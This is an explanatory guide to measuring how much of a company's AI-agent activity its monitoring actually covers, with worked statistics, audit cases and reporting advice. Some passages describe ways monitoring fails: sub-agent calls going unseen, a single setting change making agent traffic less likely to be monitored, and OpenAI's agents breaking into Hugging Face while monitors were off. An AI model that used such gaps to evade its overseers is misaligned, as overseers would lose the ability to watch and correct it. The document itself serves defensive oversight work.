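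These figures should affect which agent's records the company tries to obtain next. Obtaining usable records from another coding assistant with 100,000 harmless actions would raise action coverage from 85% to 95% and leave privileged coverage at 40%. Obtaining them from a payments agent with 2,000 actions, all privileged, would barely change action coverage but would raise privileged coverage to 60%. A manager whose target is action coverage would choose the coding assistant.

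The 85% assumes that every record from the 60 agents arrives, so the company multiplies it by the delivery rate of 90%. This is correct only if the count of actions comes from a source other than the records being tested. The company counted actions in the audit logs of its own systems. If it had counted the records it received from vendors, the lost ones would already be missing from the 850,000, and multiplying by 90% would subtract them twice.

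With 200 tests, the 95% interval for the delivery rate runs from about 85% to 93%, so delivered coverage could be from 72% to 79%. The number of agents is also uncertain. If the estimate of 180 could be off by 18 in either direction, coverage by agent is between 30% and 37%.

### Actions that never enter the total

The million actions include only those the company could observe. If a hosted coding agent edits files on the vendor's computer, or the agent in the accounting package changes a client's payment terms there, the company can count the action in the denominator only if the vendor reports it.

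Suppose the agents performed another 500,000 actions inside vendors' systems and the company has no usable records of them. Its true coverage would be 850,000 of 1,500,000, or 57%, even though the 85% was calculated correctly. The company can't correct the figure because it doesn't know how many actions are missing. It should report "85% of actions observed in our own systems" and list the vendors whose internal actions it cannot count.

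The vendor's own count can't reliably complete the total, because an action that left no record may be missing from that count too. The vendor's records are still useful, but they belong on a separate line with no percentage.

Undiscovered agents cause a similar error. If an employee runs an unapproved agent through their own account, the audit log records the agent's actions as the employee's, and the company leaves them out of its count of agent activity.

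Even a company's monitoring of its own agents can miss activity in this way. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring missed all calls by sub-agents and did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code. Changing one setting on the computer made an agent's traffic appear to come from somewhere else, so it was much less likely to be monitored. A customer whose gateway recognises agents by a name in their requests should check what happens to its totals when that name changes.

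### Testing with harmless actions

A seeded test action is a harmless action that the company has an agent perform to see whether its record arrives. It works like the acceptance test before a contract, but the company repeats it for as long as it uses the agent. An employee might ask the invoice agent to email a test invoice with a unique number in the subject line, and someone would then search the monitoring system for that number. If the number isn't there, the mail log shows whether the record is missing or the email was never sent.

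Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar check for outside evaluators examining an AI developer's monitoring. The evaluators run agent traffic through the live system to see whether that traffic is monitored. Customers can do the same with the feed they receive from a vendor, without access to the vendor's systems.

The choice of tests affects measured coverage more than the number of tests. Records may disappear mainly when something goes wrong, so testing only simple, successful requests can overstate coverage. In the Hugging Face incident, about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because the software environments had reset or runs had ended early. Tests should therefore include interrupted runs, failed calls, blocked actions and work by sub-agents, and some should take place right after a vendor's update.

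A company should calculate the delivery rate for privileged actions separately, because the overall rate of 90% mostly reflects tests of other actions. If only 20 of the 200 tests were of privileged actions and 17 of those records arrived, the delivery rate for privileged actions is 85%, with a 95% interval from about 64% to 95%. Delivered coverage of privileged actions would then be around 34% (40% × 85%), and could be as low as 26%. A company that cares most about payments and deletions should run more of its tests on them, then weight the results by how often each type of action occurs when it calculates the overall rate.

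The usual interval also assumes that losses are independent, but they often cluster in a few agents. With 200 tests spread over 60 agents, each agent gets three or four. In the extreme case, where each agent delivers either all of its records or none, repeated tests of the same agent add no information, so the 200 tests are equivalent to 60 and the interval widens to roughly 80% to 95%. Checking the 20 missing records individually is quick and usually more informative than the interval. For example, it may show that 18 of them come from five agents whose feeds need repair.

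Establishing a very high delivery rate takes many tests. If all 200 records had arrived, the true loss rate could still be about 1.5%, since the upper 95% confidence limit on the loss rate after n successes and no failures is roughly 3 ÷ n. To support a claim of 99.9% delivery, a company would need about 3,000 tests with no missing records. It would have to run them automatically, and most customers don't need that much precision to decide which feed to fix.

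The tests should also look like ordinary work to the vendor. A vendor that knows which account runs them could give that account better service, intentionally or not. Employees can run some of the tests from their normal accounts at irregular times, provided they use invented clients and keep a private list of the tests.

### Comparing records with the bill

Bills provide a second count of sessions with almost no extra work. A vendor that charges by use has a strong reason to count every session, even if its export of records is unreliable. If the bill for the invoice agent lists 1,800 sessions and the company received traces for 1,710, the missing 90, or 5%, need an explanation.

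Some of the difference may be harmless. The vendor may close its billing month in another time zone or count a repeated request as two sessions. A session that starts before midnight on the last day of the month may appear on one month's bill and in the next month's traces. The company should agree with the vendor once on how to count these cases and apply the same rules every month, because an unexplained change in the gap is more useful than the size of the gap.

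Totals can match even when records are missing. If 90 of 1,800 traces never arrive and 90 others arrive twice, the company still counts 1,800. With an itemised bill that lists run identifiers, the company can match each session to its trace and find both errors. If the vendor charges by tokens, the company can compare the bill with the total tokens in its records.

A bill leaves out free trials, may leave out failed runs, and doesn't show what happened within a session. It is a more serious problem if the vendor produces the bill from the same log as the records, because a run missing from the log would be missing from both. The company should ask which system generates the bill. For a flat subscription, it can ask for monthly usage counts instead, though the vendor has less financial reason to get them right.

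### Alarms for feeds that go quiet

Bills arrive monthly, which is too late if a feed stops on the second day. An alarm can react within hours, but the company has to decide how much silence is abnormal for each agent. If records arrive at random at an average rate of r an hour, the chance of receiving none for t hours is:

P = e^(−r × t)

At an average of eleven sessions an hour, the invoice agent would have an empty hour by chance about once in 60,000 working hours. An alarm after one empty hour is therefore reasonable, although it can also go off when work stops for lunch or public holidays. Comparing each hour with the same hour in previous weeks avoids most of these false alarms.

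This approach fails for an agent that helps close the books every quarter, because months without records are normal. The company can schedule a harmless daily task for such an agent, so that it should produce at least one record each day. The alarm then goes off if that record is missing.

Like the dates in the register, the alarms should be separate for each feed and for each agent that shares a feed. Somebody should also occasionally switch off a feed for an hour to confirm that the alarm reaches a person who knows what to do.

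Partial losses are much harder to notice. If the invoice agent's feed lost a tenth of its records, a typical day would show 77 sessions instead of 86, which is well within ordinary variation. Over a month, a loss of 180 sessions from 1,800 would stand out if demand were steady. Seeded tests often reveal such a loss sooner, because the company knows exactly how many records to expect.

### Microsoft's lost logs

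In September 2024, Microsoft lost security logs that its customers were relying on. Stewart's *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products* reports that a bug disrupted log collection between 2 and 19 September. The bug was in Microsoft's internal "monitoring agents", which are programs that collect log data, not AI agents.

Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* reports that Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and tried to limit it by periodically restarting the affected programs or servers. Customers' services kept running throughout, so a customer that checked only whether its applications worked would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

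The affected records included sign-in and activity logs from Entra, Microsoft's identity system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Entra's logs also feed Sentinel, Purview and Defender for Cloud, so the fault spread to products that customers might have checked against one another. Some of the data is permanently lost. A customer with AI agents could lose the identity log entry that links a credential to a particular agent, even if the agent's own trace is complete.

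Microsoft fixed the fault by reversing a change to the service and said it had told all affected customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Stewart's report appeared on 4 October, almost a month after Microsoft first detected the problem.

An alarm for silent feeds might not have caught this loss, because only some of the records were missing. Seeded tests would have been more likely to catch it. If a fifth of a customer's sign-in records had been disappearing at random, ten test sign-ins would have had an 89% chance of revealing at least one loss. The customer would then have known to keep its own network and application logs for longer while Microsoft investigated. Testing would not have restored the missing entries, which is a good reason to collect the most important records in a second place.

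### Where hash chains help

A vendor may offer a tamper-evident log as proof that its records are complete. These logs usually rely on a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash, or digital fingerprint, of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash of entry n. If someone alters entry 58, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 59. A customer that receives the entries can check this without the vendor's help. The customer will also notice if entry 58 goes missing in transit, because the hash stored in entry 59 will not match the hash of entry 57.

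*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source program that keeps such a log inside an AI agent. The program records tool calls, model calls, access to data and approvals, and replaces the raw arguments with hashes and redacted summaries. Zorz notes that if the vendor alone holds the chain, it can delete the records of an embarrassing day, recalculate every later hash and hand over a file that passes all the checks.

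A witness outside the vendor's control makes this much harder by regularly storing the record count and the latest hash. Suppose the witness stores a count of 412 on Tuesday evening. If the vendor later removes three of those records and rebuilds the chain, the count and the hash will no longer match the witness's copy. The customer can act as the witness, and copying two numbers every hour takes almost no effort. The vendor could still rewrite entries added since the last copy.

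Neither the chain nor the witness can reveal a record that the agent never wrote. If the agent sent 415 emails before Tuesday evening and recorded only 412, the witness would store 412 and the chain would be intact, but the mail log would show the other three. A hash chain is worth requesting because it rules out later editing, but the company still needs seeded tests and independent counts to find what the agent failed to record.

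### What AI laboratories publish

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, the highest coverage figure any AI laboratory has published. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in which a separate AI model reads each conversation within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and sends suspicious cases to people. Over five months, the model reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of which came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests.

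OpenAI can calculate this percentage because it runs both the agents and their model. Its servers handle the model calls, so it can compare the number of calls with the number its monitor reviewed. A customer of a hosted agent doesn't have the total number of calls unless the vendor supplies it.

The remaining 0.1% could still include many runs, or harmful ones. If the share is similar when counted in runs, up to 10,000 of every ten million runs go unmonitored. OpenAI said the unmonitored share came mainly from bespoke or local setups. Unusual behaviour may well be more common in those than in standard setups.

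The March figure also covered only one category of work, so it could have been accurate and still misled readers about how much OpenAI monitored. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors did not catch OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July because the monitors were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

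*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that companies report the monitored share for each type of deployment and the time between an attack and its detection. Time to detection is a stricter measure than the arrival time of a record, because a record can arrive in one minute and then wait three days for someone to read it.

Customers can follow the same advice by grouping agents by where they run. The 60 covered agents in the example might be 50 of the 70 on employees' computers, 6 of the 50 on vendors' machines and 4 of the 60 built into applications. Coverage would then be 71%, 12% and 7%. The overall figure of 33% isn't close to any of these, and it could lead the company to spend more on employees' computers, where it already has most of the records.

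GovAI's other recommendations concern what happens after a record arrives. Companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the flagged ones reach a person. Later filters can discard them. If monitors flagged 95% of attacks, filters passed on 80% of those and reviewers escalated 90% of what they saw, the whole process would catch about 68%. A customer can test its own process in the same way, by planting a few synthetic incidents and following them until somebody acts on them.

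GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about this kind of monitoring. Charnock and colleagues say developers do not disclose what overall fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor.

No AI laboratory appears to have published a coverage figure for agents that it buys from other companies, so a company can't compare its own coverage with a laboratory's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it examined whether agents used inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge. Its summary gives no coverage figure for purchased agents. Laboratories buy business software too, so they presumably have some of the same gaps as other customers.

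### Logging levels in the US government

US federal agencies have the longest public record of measuring log coverage against fixed targets, although the targets apply to computer systems in general. After the SolarWinds hack, the Office of Management and Budget set logging tiers in 2021 and told agencies to reach tier 3, the highest, by August 2023. *Cybersecurity* (2023), a Government Accountability Office audit, found that only three of 23 agencies had done so, while three were at tier 1 and 17 were at tier 0.

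In the same audit, 16 agencies reported having security monitoring software on at least 80% of their computers and similar devices. At least 13 of those 16 must therefore have missed the logging target. Installing monitoring software is evidently much easier than keeping all the required records.

The scores were low partly because of the targets. Tier 3 required an agency to meet the logging requirements at every level of importance, so an agency's tier alone did not show whether it had narrowly missed Tier 3 or barely started. OMB later concluded that some requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of logs with no clear use, were neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. It replaced the tiers in May 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). All 19 of GAO's recommendations on logging were still open that month.

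Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, sets out the new system. Vought, the director of OMB, defines levels from 0 to 4 and sets separate percentages for the inventory and for the collection of logs. Collection coverage is a share of the assets in the inventory, so the two percentages have to be multiplied to get the minimum share of all assets whose logs an agency collects:

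| Level | Assets in the inventory | Inventoried assets with the required logs | Minimum share of all assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 90% |

An agency at level 3 could thus have no logs from almost a fifth of its assets. The separate percentages are still useful because they show whether an agency needs to find more assets or collect more logs. An agency's overall level is its lowest level on any of five elements, which also include alerts, retention and log management, so an excellent inventory can't compensate for missing records.

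The company in the example has found 150 of an estimated 180 agents, or 83%, which would meet the percentage for level 2. It gets usable records from 60 of those 150, or 40%, which is below the percentage for level 1, so its overall level would be 0. OMB's levels apply to hardware and software assets, not AI agents, but they include systems that third parties run on an agency's behalf.

High percentages also don't guarantee usable logs. CISA published the technical guidance for the new system on 20 August 2026 (Barmettler, 2026, *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*). According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, the guidance warns that a fully connected source can be useless if its data arrive late, lack important details or have unreliable timestamps. It includes checklists that private companies can use, with a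 question about whether staff would notice if logging got worse. Agencies have until 18 December 2026 to reach level 1 and until July 2027 to reach level 3, so it is too early to know whether they will do better than they did under the old tiers.

### The Gravitee survey

The widely repeated claim that about half of companies' AI agents are unmonitored comes from a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Accounts of the survey disagree about whether 47% is the share of agents that are monitored or the share that are not. The announcement by Gravitee (2026) says that 47% of agents are "not actively monitored and not secured". *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, by the pseudonymous blogger t49qnsx7qt-kpanks, says that only 47.1% are monitored or secured.

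These statements contradict each other, since an agent that is not "monitored or secured" is neither monitored nor secured. The blogger's version leaves about 53% of agents without monitoring or security, compared with 47% in the announcement. Bhagyashree's *How to Measure AI Agent Security Coverage* gives average monitoring coverage as 52% and says it had changed little in four months, which suggests the survey had more than one round. The reported samples also differ, with 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents in the announcement and 919 executives and practitioners in Claw Times.

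Gravitee's announcement is the most direct of these sources, but a wording error could have reversed its figure. The safest conclusion is that respondents estimated that about half of agents are monitored. The survey is not good evidence of whether most agents are monitored.

The figure is also an average of companies' percentages, which can be very different from the percentage of all agents that are monitored. Suppose one company monitors 9 of its 10 agents (90%) and another monitors 99 of its 990 (10%). The average of the two percentages is 50%, but only 108 of the 1,000 agents (11%) are monitored. Gravitee's announcement applies the percentage to an estimated three million agents and arrives at about 1.5 million that are "at risk of going rogue". The three million is extrapolated from the average number of agents that respondents reported.

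Respondents could also count only the agents they knew about, and "actively monitored" might mean anything from a complete trace to a monthly usage chart. The survey is reasonable evidence that many technology executives do not believe they monitor all their agents. Later rounds could show whether that belief is changing if they use the same question and similar respondents. Bhagyashree reports that executives' confidence in their visibility into their agents rose from 82.6% to 91.8% while coverage barely changed. If the rounds were comparable, a company should also be wary of relying on its own executives' confidence.

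### A one-page report

A company's own report should separate known gaps in coverage from what the company doesn't know. If a known agent sends no records, someone can negotiate for them, collect them another way or restrict the agent. If there may be agents nobody has found, the company needs another search. Combining the two problems in a single percentage makes it hard to decide who should do what.

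The example would give a report like this:

> **Agent monitoring coverage, November 2026**
>
> | Population | Covered | Uncovered | Unknown |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Agents: 150 found, about 180 estimated | 60 | 90 (45 send inadequate records, 45 send none) | About 30 undiscovered; range 12 to 48 |
> | Actions in our own systems: 1,000,000 observed | About 765,000 | About 235,000 (150,000 by agents without usable records, 85,000 with lost records) | Agent actions logged under employees' names |
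> | Privileged actions in our own systems: 10,000 observed | About 3,400 | About 6,600 | Same as above |
> | Actions inside vendors' systems | 220,000 records received | Cannot calculate | Total number of actions |
> | Risk scenarios: 10 listed | 4 passed a test | 3 failed | 3 untested |
>
> In delivery tests, 180 of 200 records arrived, 150 of them within 15 minutes; for privileged actions, 17 of 20 arrived. Across all feeds, 78% of records had every required field. Two feeds went quiet and have been repaired; the longest interruption lasted 31 hours. The vendor of the invoice agent is investigating why 5% of the agent's billed sessions have no trace. The largest known gap is the payments agent, which has 2,000 privileged actions and no usable records. **The head of finance needs to decide by 11 December whether to withdraw its permission to make payments until the vendor supplies a trace.**

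The numbers of covered and lost actions are estimates from the delivery tests, so the company should keep the underlying counts and intervals in an appendix. It should also keep its definitions the same between reports. If it has to change one, it can calculate the previous month's figures under both the old and new definitions.

A better search can make coverage appear to fall. If the company finds 20 of the 30 missing agents and none of those 20 sends usable records, coverage of the agents it has found drops from 40% (60 of 150) to 35% (60 of 170). Coverage of the estimated total stays at 33% (60 of 180), and the 20 agents move from the "unknown" column to "uncovered". The report should show that move as progress, or the people searching for agents will have a reason to stop.
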